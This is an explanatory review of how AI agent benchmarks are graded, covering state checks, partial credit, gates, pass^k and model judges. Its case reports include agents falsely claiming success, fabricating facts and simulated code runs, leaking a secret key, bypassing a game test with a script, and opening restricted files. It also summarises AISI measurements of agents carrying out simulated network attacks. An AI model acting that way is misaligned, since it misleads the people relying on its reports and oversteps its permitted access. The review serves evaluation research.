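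Some tasks have an additional condition, which Zhu, Wu and colleagues call a gate. In many of the memory tasks, for example, the agent has to retrieve certain facts about the user as well as finish the job. The model Qwen-3.8-Max failed the gate in 66 of the 376 memory tasks, and in another 35 it passed the gate but did not complete the task. A developer can use these separate results to decide whether to work on retrieval or on the steps after it. But passing a gate does not show that the agent used what it retrieved, as Zhu, Wu and colleagues acknowledge. An agent can also fail the gate for skipping the required step even if it reached the right result.

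In *STAGE-Claw*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to build whole tasks, each with its own checker. People supplied 40 short hints, each naming a situation in which someone might use a personal assistant. From each hint, the model wrote a request, instructions for setting up the environment, the correct outcome and a program to check for that outcome. The agents being tested saw only the request and the environment. They worked with real applications for files, calendars, email, notes and reminders.

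A second agent reviewed each task. It rebuilt the environment twice from a clean start and compared the two initial states, because a difference between them could change the score. It also checked that the task was complete, objectively scored and hard enough. Tasks that scored 80 or less out of 100 went back for repair. An accepted task needed 2.67 rounds of repair on average and cost about $35 to $40 to build. The reviewing agent did not attempt the task, so its approval did not show that a correct solution would pass. Three human annotators then examined the tasks, including the correct outcomes and the scoring.

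How well a state check works also depends on how the software reads the applications. For files, STAGE-Claw records the complete contents in condensed form. But the paper's example commands retrieve only the names of reminders and the titles of notes, so comparing those lists would miss a wrong due date or an edit to the text of a note. The calendar command covers the 30 days from the current date, so the period it examines shifts each day unless the developers set the clock to a fixed date.

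Liang and colleagues also made a version of the tasks in which agents described the changes in text instead of making them. The average score rose from 59.8 to 66.7 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 59.7 to 64.6 for Qwen3.5-Plus. They conclude that grading text alone overstates an agent's ability. But agents in the text version also did not have to operate the applications, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the grading. In seven of the 80 pairs of runs, they attributed the gap to a failure of execution, and the text version scored 77 points higher on average. Those seven pairs account for all of the net increase, since the text version scored lower on average across the other 73.

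### Tasks of an hour or more

Longer tasks need more items, so their checkers can fail in more places. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 computer tasks with an average of 27 checkpoints each. The developers built their own versions of 31 websites, including an email service, a bank and a team chat. They can set the sites' starting data, and the checker can read the data when the run ends.

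In one task, the agent has to claim expenses for a conference trip. A policy document gives the account code for each type of expense. The receipts are in an email inbox, the charges are on a bank statement, and the employee number appears only in an earlier claim. One agent took 493 steps to gather this information and fill in and submit the form. It scored 0.76 out of 1 because it had entered some details of the daily allowance wrongly and left a few images out of the supporting documents. An item that tested only whether a claim was submitted would have missed these errors.

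The checker tests every checkpoint against the final state and requires no fixed order, so an agent can read the bank statement before or after the emails. This also works for tasks whose requirements change during the run. In a purchasing task, a manager posts spending rules in the team chat, then later raises the hardware budget and changes the approved supplier. An agent that follows only the original rules will produce the wrong order form, so the checker does not need to track whether or when the agent read the later messages.

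Programs run most of the tests. Model judges account for 11.5% of the total score and at most half the score of any task. They answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether an edited image meets a stated requirement. The developers tested each judge's instructions on correct results and on wrong results that looked similar. In a separate test on 20 tasks, four judge models agreed with human labels on 93% to 98.5% of the items. The judges were generally more reliable on text than on images.

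The rest of the checklist goes through three rounds of testing. First, a coding agent writes tests for the scoring program, including attempts to get points without doing the work. Two people then complete the task independently and check whether the instructions and the scoring make sense. Finally, several strong AI agents attempt the task, which can reveal solutions the author did not think of.

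These audits look for both wrong passes and wrong fails. For example, one task asks for the shortest walking route between several places, but the checker tests only the places on the route, so an agent could pass with a driving route. Wrong fails can arise when a checker rejects harmless formatting differences. If the developers can describe all the acceptable answers, they make the test more tolerant. Otherwise, they make the instruction more precise or remove the task.

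Testing checklist items against the state can still produce grading errors. In a visa task, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that a financial certificate showed $12,000 when the applicant needed $18,000. It asked for a new certificate, checked it and submitted the application. According to the paper, the run still lost points because the checker mishandled equivalent forms of an answer.

*OSWorld 2.0* treats side effects differently from Agent-Diff, running additional safety checks for some tasks and reporting the results separately from the score. The eight kinds of check include tests for leaked passwords or keys, damaged documents, a full disk and new users with high-level permissions. In one run, an agent successfully uploaded a software project but included a secret key from one of its files. In another, an agent downloaded 372 MB of audio when the disk had only about 398 MB free, and ended up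 filling it.

A strict closed-world rule would be hard to apply to a whole desktop computer. Programs constantly write temporary files, logs and browsing history, so authors would need a long list of exceptions. The eight checks avoid this problem, but they cover only the kinds of damage the developers anticipated. Their results also do not affect the score, so an agent can get full marks for a task in which it leaked a key, and readers need to see the check results alongside the score.

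### Writing the items

An item should test the outcome unless the method is part of the request. One TheAgentCompany task asks for a summary of project figures and gives a point for opening the "Analytics" page in Plane. An agent that got the same figures another way would lose that point. Xu and colleagues reduce this problem by giving full credit for a sound final product when a checker has misjudged an intermediate step.

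Agents work in very different ways, so items that test the method can favour some agents over others. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 relied mainly on code, files or programming interfaces in 77 of its 108 runs. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 15 and more often used the visible interface or a mixture of the two. An item that required particular clicks would penalise GPT-5.5 even when its results were right.

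Completing a required step can also be a poor sign of success. In one part of MobilePA-Bench, agents have to load a "skill", a set of instructions for a procedure, before carrying out the procedure. Gemini-3.6-Flash loaded the right skills in 98.5% of runs, but it both loaded them and completed the task in only 68.5%. Giving points for loading skills would therefore overstate its performance.

Developers may still have good reason to test an agent's method if their benchmark aims to measure a particular ability. One *OSWorld 2.0* task uses a browser game to test whether an agent can react to a moving screen. GPT-5.5 reached the required score by inserting a script that read the screen and played the game, which showed little about that ability. Developers who want to exclude such solutions should say so in the instruction and add an item that tests for them.

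Items should also be as independent as the work allows. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), another benchmark of computer tasks, divides each task into an average of 9.2 subgoals, and the agent has to complete the earlier ones before attempting the later ones. If it gets stuck on the third of nine, it also misses the remaining six. The number of completed subgoals shows how far the agent got, but the seven missed subgoals are not seven separate mistakes.

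Some dependence between items comes from how the author writes them. Suppose a checklist for the delivery task has one item for whether a refund exists and another for its amount. An agent that forgets the refund fails both, whereas a single item for a $12 refund would count the omission once.

If the agent wrongly moves the delivery to Thursday and tells the customer "Thursday", it fails both the delivery item and the message item for one mistake. The author could instead require the message to give whatever date is in the delivery record. The message item would then test whether the agent told the customer the truth, and only the delivery item would fail. But the message item would also pass if the agent left the delivery on Wednesday and wrote to confirm Wednesday. Which version is better depends on whether the author wants the message item to measure honesty or completion.

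Conditions on what must not change work best as requirements for the whole run. If "no other order has changed" were an ordinary item worth points, an agent could earn those points by doing nothing. Under the closed-world rule, an agent earns no points for leaving the other orders alone but fails if it changes one. Where that rule is impractical, the author can name the records and files that most need protection.

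Checklist items should test for a change made during the run, not just for something that exists at the end. If the shop wrote to customer C-17 last week about a different Friday delivery, a search of all messages would find that message and pass an agent that sent nothing. Restricting the search to messages added during the run avoids this.

Items should also identify people and records by something the agent cannot easily change. In the case of the renamed colleague, a test that checked only the recipient's name could have accepted a message to the wrong person. A test that used the colleague's permanent account number would have rejected it, and a closed-world rule covering the user table would also have flagged the new name.

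## From items to a score: partial credit, all-or-nothing and repeated runs

A checker that tests ten items returns ten verdicts, but a leaderboard needs one number for each agent. The rule for combining the verdicts can change that number a great deal, even when every verdict is right.

### Ten steps at 90%

Suppose a task has ten steps and an agent completes each with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a run passes only if the agent completes all ten steps, which happens with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. Under partial credit, a run's score is the share of steps completed, so the average score is 0.90.

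Now suppose each step needs the one before it, like the subgoals in *OSWorld-Pro*. The agent then completes the third step with probability 0.9³ = 0.73 and the tenth with probability 0.35. The average share of steps completed is:

(0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰)/10 = 0.59

The all-or-nothing score is still 0.35, because the agent must succeed at all ten steps either way. Partial credit therefore depends on both how the steps are linked and how well the agent does them.

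| Chance of completing each step | All-or-nothing | Partial credit, independent steps | Partial credit, each step needs the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

All-or-nothing scoring hides differences between weak agents and magnifies differences between strong ones. On 100 tasks of ten independent steps each, an agent with a 0.50 chance of completing each step would probably pass none, and an agent with a 0.70 chance would pass about three. Raising the chance from 0.98 to 0.99 adds one point to the partial-credit score but about nine points to the all-or-nothing score.

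### Bonuses and gates

Li and colleagues use all-or-nothing scoring. As in τ-bench, each check is worth 0 or 1 and a run's score is the product of its checks, so one failed check makes the score zero.

TheAgentCompany, the simulated software firm, reports two scores. The full completion score, S_full, is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. The partial completion score gives half its weight to the share of points and half to full completion:

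S_partial = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × S_full

Xu and colleagues added the second half of the score to reward finishing the task. The agent that earned four of the eight points for tidying up a sprint scores 0.25. It would have scored 0.44 with seven points and 1 with all eight.

Their best agent in 2025, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average partial score of 39.3%. Solving the formula for the share of points gives 2 × 39.3 − 30.3, or about 48%. Since the agent earned every point on the tasks it completed, it must have earned about 26% of the points on the rest. The partial score is lower than the share of points the agent earned and higher than the share of tasks it completed, so it would be wrong to read it as the share of work done.

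Agent-Diff has no bonus for finishing, but its closed-world rule is a gate that can set a task's score to zero. For each task:

s = clean × (number of assertions that hold)

Here "clean" is 1 if the run had no side effects and 0 if it had any. Pysklo and colleagues calculate the overall score by adding up s for all tasks and dividing by the total number of assertions. A task with ten assertions therefore counts five times as much as a task with two. They also report the pass rate, the share of tasks passed under the closed-world rule.

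The furniture-shop delivery shows how the rules differ. Its checklist has three items (delivery moved, fee refunded, customer told), here worth one point each:

| Run | Share of items | TheAgentCompany's partial score | Agent-Diff's score, as a share | All-or-nothing with the side-effect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does everything asked | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves the delivery and confirms both changes, but issues no refund | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
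| Does everything asked and also cancels another order | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gates can also deny partial credit to runs that fail the most important items. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) describes 50 tasks at two simulated banks, graded by a mixture of state checks and a model judge. Failing any mandatory requirement makes the score zero. Otherwise the agent earns credit for the share of requirements it met. In the 25 tasks where the agent receives its whole assignment at the start, the mandatory requirements include the correct main decision and the actions that carry it out. Under this rule, only 4 to 28 of each model's 200 runs scored between zero and full marks. The published means imply that these runs averaged about 0.9, so partial credit in these tasks mostly went to runs that missed something minor.

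A gate gives very different failures the same score. Rupawalla found 41 attempts in which an agent made a payment that didn't match its approval, and all 41 scored zero. In most of them, the agent paid before anyone had approved or paid more than the approved amount. In five, it paid $20.47 less than the approved amount. A bank might reasonably forbid all of these, but it couldn't learn from the scores alone which kind of mistake to expect.

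### When the measures disagree

Agent-Diff's results show how much the choice of measure can matter. These are four of the nine models, tested without documentation for the services:

| Model | Score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v3.2 | 88.1 | 76% |
| grok-4.1-fast | 74.9 | 52% |
| gemini-3-flash | 73.8 | 67% |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 49.3 | 50% |

Grok-4.1-fast scores about the same as gemini-3-flash, since the difference of 1.1 points is well within the margin of error, but its task pass rate is 15 points lower. Either grok-4.1-fast left more tasks partly done without side effects, or it did relatively well on the tasks with many assertions, and the overall score mixes the two effects.

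The weighting is easier to see in the result for claude-haiku-4.5, whose score is slightly lower than its pass rate. If every task counted equally, the score could not be lower than the pass rate, because each passed task would earn full marks and any partial credit on failed tasks would only add to the total. The score is lower here because long tasks weigh more and the model passed mainly short ones.

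The choice of measure can also change an experiment's conclusion. When Pysklo and colleagues gave the agents documentation for the service they were using, the pass rate rose by 7.0 points on average, a clear improvement. The score rose by only 2.4 points, which could easily be chance. They suggest that documentation helps agents finish simple tasks but helps less on tasks with many assertions. A developer who looked only at the score might have decided to leave the documentation out.

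In the single-turn tasks of *Bank-World*, Gemini 4 Argon averaged higher than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.51 against 0.44), but Opus earned full marks in more attempts (84 against 77). Gemini had 28 partly successful attempts and Opus had four. With only 25 tasks, the uncertainty is too large to say which model is better on either measure.

### What partial credit adds and what it distorts

The best argument for partial credit is that it distinguishes between agents that rarely finish a task. If every agent scores close to zero under all-or-nothing grading, developers can't tell whether a change to the model or its scaffold helped. Partial credit can show an improvement long before the first complete success.

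Item results also show where an agent fails, as in the sprint task. In one *Bank-World* task, the agent has to settle the sale of a truck, repay the loan on it and arrange delivery of the title. Opus divided the money correctly in all eight attempts but described the status of the title truthfully in only four. GPT-6.1 Sol described the title's status truthfully in eight attempts but divided the money correctly in only two. Opus passed the whole task twice and Sol never did, but those totals don't show that the two models need different fixes. Across the single-turn tasks, agents reached an acceptable main decision in 574 attempts but failed to carry out the required actions in 173 of them.

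A benchmark has to publish the result for each item if readers are to see where agents fail, but it doesn't have to add those results up into a partial-credit score. It can grade each run as all-or-nothing and still list the items that the run failed.

Adding up the items lets easy ones inflate the score. If four of ten items ask only for things that almost any agent does, such as opening the right file, an agent that does none of the real work gets 0.4. In TheAgentCompany's tax-form task, contacting the right finance director is worth three of the eight points, so an agent could earn 0.375 with a form full of errors. The benchmark's formula halves this to 0.19, but it also halves the score of every other unfinished run, including one that was nearly right.

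The weights are also a matter of judgement, even when a second person reviews them, as in TheAgentCompany. Suppose one agent moves the furniture delivery and writes to the customer, while another only issues the refund. With one point per item, the first agent leads by 0.67 to 0.33. If the shop decides that money matters most and makes the refund worth four points, the second agent leads by 0.67 to 0.33.

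The most serious problem with partial credit in operational work is that a partly finished job may be useless, or worse than doing nothing. In the furniture shop, the agent that confirms a refund it never issued meets two items out of three, but the customer would have been better off with no message, because they would have known to ask again. Similarly, a transfer that takes money from one account without adding it to the other is worse than no transfer, even though the agent has done half the steps.

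Even a correct total can hide harm. In another *Bank-World* task, agents had to divide $40,000 in cash among three business partners. All 32 attempts paid out exactly $40,000, but in 15 of them the agent left an unpaid $275 debt out of the calculation. One partner received $165 too much, and the other two received $96.25 and $68.75 too little. An item that tested only the total would have given credit to all 15 attempts. Rupawalla's grader tests each partner's payment and rejects those attempts.

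Partial credit makes sense when a person will continue the unfinished work, because a half-completed report or a set of collected records may save them time. If nobody will look at the work again, an all-or-nothing score is closer to what the user gets. The choice affects training as well as leaderboards, because some developers use checklist scores as rewards.

### Steps completed in simulated network attacks

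Partial progress means something different when developers hope an agent cannot do the task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, measures how far agents get in attacks on simulated computer networks. One of its exercises has 32 steps, ending with the takeover of a company's network.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With the same compute limit, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. With a larger limit, the best single run completed 22. No run completed every step, so a count of full completions would have stayed at zero even though the agents were getting steadily closer to finishing.

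The next model, Mythos Preview, was the first to finish the exercise. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it finished in three of ten attempts in April 2026 and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 with the larger limit. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then finished in six of ten attempts.

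The average number of steps completed gave earlier warning here, but it is a poor measure of how much of the attack remained. The best run in the first study completed 69% of the steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about six of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, or about 43% of the work. The later steps were harder, so an agent could seem closer to finishing than it was.

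Neither measure had a gate for side effects like Agent-Diff's. The April exercise had no active defenders, and agents lost no points for actions that would have set off an alarm. In a defended network, one alarm could make the steps already completed useless to an attacker.

On AISI's hardest exercise so far, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The set-up contained a configuration error, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the models' cyber safeguards were off. The results show that the newer models could complete the whole attack under those conditions, but not whether GPT-5.6 Sol failed at the start or just before the end. Someone trying to anticipate the next model's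 performance would want to know how far it got.

### Credit for doing better than required

All-or-nothing scoring can also become uninformative when most agents pass. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored published runs from eight benchmarks and argue that graded credit would keep many of these benchmarks useful for longer. Their main evidence comes from tasks that produce a measured quantity, such as a program's speed or a contest score.

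Dong and colleagues sorted agents into tiers, grouping together those that a statistical test could not distinguish. On ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests, the official contest scores separate the top ten models into three tiers. When they instead counted each run as a pass if it matched the median human contestant, all ten models fell into a single tier, although nearly half of all runs on the benchmark had beaten that human. Giving partial credit to runs below the human's level didn't separate the models, but giving credit for how far a run exceeded that level restored the three tiers.

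Raising the pass mark to match the contest winner split the newest models into two tiers, but 89% of the earlier models then scored zero on every task. Each pass mark distinguished agents only within one range of ability.

The score that Dong and colleagues propose places each result between a baseline and a strong reference solution. If J is the measured quantity:

score = G × min(3, max(0, log(J/J_base) / log(J_ref/J_base)))

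G is 1 if the result passes an acceptance check and 0 if it fails. A result at the baseline scores 0, and one that matches the reference scores 1. If the reference makes a program four times as fast, an agent that makes it twice as fast scores 0.5, and one that makes it 16 times as fast scores 2. The limit of 3 stops one exceptional result from dominating the average.

More detailed scoring helps only if it covers the range in which the agents differ. On SWE-fficiency, where agents speed up existing software, partial credit for results below the reference separated the models best, sorting them into five tiers compared with four for pass/fail. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass/fail already separated the leading models, and graded credit made the ranking slightly less clear.

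Little of this carries over directly to customer service and office work. Dong and colleagues examined samples of 20 tasks from τ²-bench and 30 from OSWorld-Verified and found none that compared a measured quantity with a threshold. Because the samples are small, up to 10% or 15% of the tasks might still do so. But most operational tasks have a correct result that cannot be improved on. If a customer is owed $12, a refund of $15 is a mistake, and once a ticket is closed, the agent has nothing further to gain by working on it.

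The study also doesn't support giving credit for unfinished operational work. Because the formula multiplies by G, a result that fails the acceptance check scores zero, so only acceptable results are ranked by quality. Partial credit on a checklist mostly ranks unacceptable results by how much of the work they contain. Some operational tasks could use the formula's approach. For example, an agent asked to find a cheap flight could score zero unless the flight meets the traveller's fixed requirements, and score higher the lower the price.

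Small differences between leading agents are often not statistically significant. Among the seven agents that Dong and colleagues could test on OSWorld-Verified, no two adjacent in the ranking differed significantly. They recommend using better checkers and more tasks or attempts, reporting tiers instead of exact ranks, and reporting cost separately from quality. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, six leading agents with statistically indistinguishable pass rates differed by a factor of 7.3 in the amount of text they typically processed per run. That difference could be more useful to a company choosing an agent for routine refunds than a more precise pass rate.

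### The chance of succeeding every time

Agents can give different results on the same task because language models choose their words partly at random. A shop whose agent handles the same kind of refund every day needs to know how often the agent succeeds and whether its failures are spread over all tasks or confined to a few. *τ-bench* introduced a measure for this called pass^k, the chance that k runs of a task all succeed, averaged over tasks.

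If an agent succeeds in c out of n runs of a task, Yao and colleagues estimate its value for that task as:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, so the formula gives the share of possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. Suppose an agent succeeds in six runs out of eight. Both runs succeeded in 15 of the 28 possible pairs, so pass^2 is 15/28 ≈ 0.54. The estimate falls to 15/70 ≈ 0.21 for groups of four and to zero for all eight.

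An older measure with a similar name, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. In the example, pass@2 is 27/28 = 0.96. It suits a programmer who can test several attempts and keep the one that works, but it is less useful to a customer who gets only one attempt at a refund.

Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^k scores. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails the rest has a pass^8 of 50%. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task has a pass^8 of 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. A company could safely give the first agent the tasks it always completes, but it would have to check everything the second agent did.

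The multi-turn tasks in *Bank-World*, in which a simulated employee answers questions and changes instructions, show a milder version of this contrast. Each model attempted each of the 25 tasks eight times:

| Model | Single-run pass rate | pass^2 | pass^4 | pass^8 | Tasks passed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 29.6% | 15.5% | 8.0% | 18 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 36.3% | 28.6% | 20.0% | 14 |
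| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 20.3% | 10.2% | 4.0% | 19 |
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 22 |

Opus has the highest pass rate in single runs, but Sol is ahead once two runs must both succeed. Grok passed more tasks at least once than any other model, but it passed none in every run. Sol's lead over Opus at pass^8 is small, though, at five of the 25 tasks against two. Repeating the same tasks also doesn't remove the uncertainty about how a model would do on others. The 95% interval for Opus's single-run pass rate still runs from 30.5% to 57.5%.

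Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times, which gives a firmer basis for comparison. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of single attempts and succeeded all 20 times on 47.5% of the tasks. Moonshot's Kimi-K3 passed 57.4% of single attempts but succeeded all 20 times on only 17.6% of the tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, passed 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time, so many of its failures were on tasks it was capable of doing.

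Such results require repeated runs, but *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that papers often report only the single-run pass rate, and often compute it from one run per task. Even with repeated runs, pass^k predicts how likely k new runs are to all succeed only if the runs are independent and the conditions stay the same. Real customers differ in their records and in how they phrase requests, so an agent may be less consistent with them than with one simulated customer.

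Benchmarks with partial credit must also choose the score at which a run counts as a success. *Claw-Eval* (2026) uses 0.75 and counts a task for pass^3 only if all three runs reach that score. Moving the threshold to 0.70 or 0.80 barely changed the ranking of models. At 0.90, the rank correlation with the original order fell to 0.74, meaning about one in eight pairs of models switched order.

Checker errors also affect pass^k, and how much depends on their distribution. Suppose an agent always does every task correctly, but the checker wrongly fails 10% of its runs. If those wrong fails occur at random, the single-run pass rate is 0.90 but pass^8 is only 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, and the agent looks unreliable. If the checker instead rejects every run on a tenth of the tasks, because it doesn't accept the agent's usual method, pass^8 is still 0.90. Repetition removes most random wrong passes, since they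 almost never happen eight times in a row, but it doesn't remove wrong passes on tasks that an agent can always pass without doing the work.

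## The same runs under different graders

Graders that check different evidence can score the same run differently. This is easiest to see when an agent reports success but the records show that it failed.

### Failures behind a closing message

Microsoft ran each of 12 models 20 times on each of the 507 business tasks in ThinkingBox-Bench. It graded all 121,680 runs with state checks and narrow questions to a model judge. The best model, GPT-5.4, passed 65.4% of its runs, and the weakest, Mistral-Large-3, passed 4.7%. GPT-5.4 passed 128 tasks on every attempt and never passed 45 others. The pass counts alone can't show whether those 45 tasks were too hard for it or their checks rejected something it always did.

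The quiet-room task compares a hash of the final database with a hash of the expected one. A hash is a short code that a program computes from the data, and in practice any change to the data changes the code. A mismatch therefore shows that something is wrong without showing what. To find the causes, Microsoft examined the trajectories of the failed runs and put each run in one category:

| Main cause of failure | Average share of failed runs |
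|---|---|
| A tool error or unsuccessful lookup from which the agent did not recover | 77.5% |
| A successful change to the wrong record, or with the wrong value | 12.1% |
| An incomplete, contradictory or premature reply | 7.9% |
| No attempt at the required change | 2.5% |

The quiet-room agent looked up a booking and claimed an update it had never attempted, which is the rarest category. Wrong changes are about five times as common. In the runs with wrong changes, the tool did report success, so a grader that only checked for a successful call could pass them, but comparing the records with the expected ones catches them.

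Microsoft does not report how many of the failed runs ended with a claim of success, so we can't tell from its results how many would have passed a grader that read only the closing message. Advani provides better evidence from τ²-bench, where nearly half of the failed airline and retail runs ended with the agent falsely claiming success.

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) compares model judges with a program that reads the log of an agent's tool calls. The agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered 96 questions about a simulated company by searching its documents. One question asked whether a page involving an employee called Jamie had appeared on the company's internal wiki on 2 March 2026. The page existed, but the agent never opened it and answered that there was no such page.

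Flynt gave the question and the agent's answer to two model judges. Kimi-K2.6 scored the answer 0.90 and ChatGPT-5.5 scored it 0.85. Kimi-K2.6 credited the agent with checking "all Confluence activity on that date" (Confluence is the wiki software). Based on the log of which of 11 relevant documents the agent had fetched, GroundEval's program gave the answer 0 and the search 0.273. The run scored 0.191 overall, with the answer weighted 30% and the search 70%.

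The judges had neither the right answer nor the log, so the case shows that a judge can tell little from a fluent answer alone. It doesn't show that a program would grade better than a judge given the same evidence. Simply comparing the agent's answer with the right one would also have given this run a failing grade. GroundEval is meant to catch right answers that rest on evidence the agent should not have used, yet the agent's answer was wrong in all three cases that Flynt describes in detail.

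### How consistent a model judge is

MCP-Atlas is a tool-use benchmark in which one model judge grades every task by comparing the agent's answer with a list of factual claims. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this judge on 500 tasks by giving it answers with known correct verdicts. The judge's instructions allow numbers to be off by up to 5%.

| Answer given to the judge | Correct verdict | Tasks the judge got wrong |
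|---|---|---|
| The reference claims, word for word | Pass | 25 |
| A correct paraphrase | Pass | 47 |
| Numbers off by 4% | Pass | 100 |
| Numbers off by 6% | Fail | 40 |

Zhang and colleagues also gave the judge the same input twice at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. The verdict changed on 72 tasks. At least one verdict in each of those pairs must be wrong, so at least 72 of the 1,000 verdicts (7.2%) were wrong.

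Because the test answers were artificial, these figures don't give the judge's error rate on agents' real answers, but they do suggest how to divide the work between a model and a program. A model could find the reported number x in the text, and a program can then apply the 5% limit exactly by testing whether |x − r| ≤ 0.05|r|, where r is the reference number. The judge is better suited to paraphrases, since it accepted 453 of the 500 and a search for the exact reference wording would have rejected most of them.

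A state check that depends only on stored records gives the same verdict every time it runs on them. This makes a disputed verdict easy to reproduce, but a badly written check will also fail the same correct solution every time. Zhang and colleagues found faults in state-comparing graders too.

### What the final state cannot show

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a refund that requires confirmation first. An agent that asks before issuing the refund and one that issues it immediately can leave identical records. When they do, a grader that checks only the state before and after the run must give both the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them no matter how carefully its author wrote the conditions.

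Reading data usually doesn't change the business records either. An agent that looks up the refund limit and one that guesses it correctly can produce the same database, but the guessing agent will go wrong when the shop changes the limit. An agent can also read private information in another customer's file without changing the file.

In one of Flynt's cases, the agent had to determine whether Patty, who works in human resources, could have known by 24 February about a design discussion between two colleagues. The discussion was recorded only in meeting transcripts, which people in her role can't open. The agent opened transcripts anyway and answered yes because Patty had attended a meeting with both colleagues. The log of tool calls showed seven access violations, none of which would appear in a comparison of the company's documents before and after the run.

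GroundEval is supposed to penalise such violations by multiplying the score by (1 − v)², where v is the violation rate. But the published score for this run, 0.230, equals the score without that penalty (0.4 × 0 for the answer plus 0.6 × 0.384 for the search). Flynt therefore seems not to have applied the multiplier, even though the grader recorded the violations correctly.

Changes that an agent later reverses, such as a message it posts to the wrong channel and then deletes, are also missing from the final state. Developers can make some of this evidence available to a state check by logging every read and write in a table that the agent can't edit. A program could then query the table after the run and find the opened file and the deleted message. Consent is harder to check because a box marked "customer agreed" proves little if the agent can tick it without asking, so the grader still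 needs the conversation.

### Grading the process

In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks for critical work should grade the process as well as the outcome. An agent can reach a correct answer by relying on outdated knowledge, skipping a required check or pretending to have used a tool. The success may be luck, and when a similar run fails, nobody can tell which step went wrong. In medicine or law, a plausible result can persuade people to trust reasoning that the agent made up.

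Their remedy is a compliance checklist, a list of yes-or-no questions about the run that people write alongside each task. A model judge reads the whole trajectory and answers the questions. The compliance score is the share of yes answers, with more weight on steps that are riskier to skip.

One research task asks how many points the Formula 1 drivers older than 28 scored in a particular race. Its checklist has 12 items, including finding the race calendar, getting the results and adding up the points with a code tool. Three OpenAI models attempted it:

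| Agent's model | Compliance score (out of 100) | Answer | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | Right | Added up the points without the code tool |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 97 | Wrong | Made a mistake in reasoning about the drivers |
| o3-mini | 25 | Wrong | Skipped the calendar, made up the next race and simulated running code |

Outcome grading gives GPT-4.1-mini and o3-mini the same result, although GPT-4.1-mini did nearly all the research and o3-mini made up much of it. A developer would need to fix different things in each.

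Process grading can bring back the problem of rejecting valid alternatives. GPT-4.1 lost 16 points for adding a few small numbers correctly without a tool. Gritta and colleagues had made that step mandatory, though they leave open whether the model should have used a tool. Another checklist item requires a search for the full season's calendar, even though an article about one race might name the next. This is a milder version of the fault that Microsoft finds in tests that check for a fixed sequence of tools. Gritta and colleagues acknowledge the problem, saying that checklists should allow "flexible paths" to the answer, which they call a "tricky balancing act". They also recommend inspecting runs where compliance and accuracy diverge, because the agent may have found a new route.

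The objection that checking steps rejects valid alternatives is strong when a step matters only as a means to the result. Most users would not care whether the agent used a calculator as long as the total was correct. The objection is much weaker when the step matters in itself. If a shop requires consent before a refund, a refund without consent is a failure even if the amount is right.

Looking up a rule falls between these cases. A correct guess does no harm in a single run, but a habit of guessing will eventually cause harm. A benchmark can test for that habit by changing the rule between runs and checking whether the agent's decisions change with it. Because this test grades outcomes, it doesn't need to prescribe which page the agent opens.

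The study by Gritta and colleagues is too small to show whether better compliance leads to better results. It covers 20 tasks, 15 of them from the existing GAIA benchmark. On those 15, o3-mini answered six correctly with an average compliance score of 44, while GPT-4.1-mini answered five correctly with a score of 70. The best judge agreed with human labels on 95.6% of checklist answers for the GAIA tasks and 98.1% for the five new ones. This suggests that a model can apply such a checklist reliably, but it doesn't show whether the checklist includes the right steps.

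### Judges that can inspect the records

A judge doesn't have to rely on the agent's account. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru et al., 2026) compared five graders on the same 100 runs of a personal assistant. Two people independently labelled 2,586 checklist items as met or unmet. They agreed on 95%, and a senior annotator settled the rest. About 30% of the items were unmet.

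All five graders used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but with different evidence and procedures. None was a hand-written program that checks the state, so the comparison shows what a model judge gains from access to the state, but not whether such programs grade better than model judges.

| Grader | Evidence besides the request and the final reply | Unmet items it passed | Met items it failed | F1 |
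|---|---|---|---|---|
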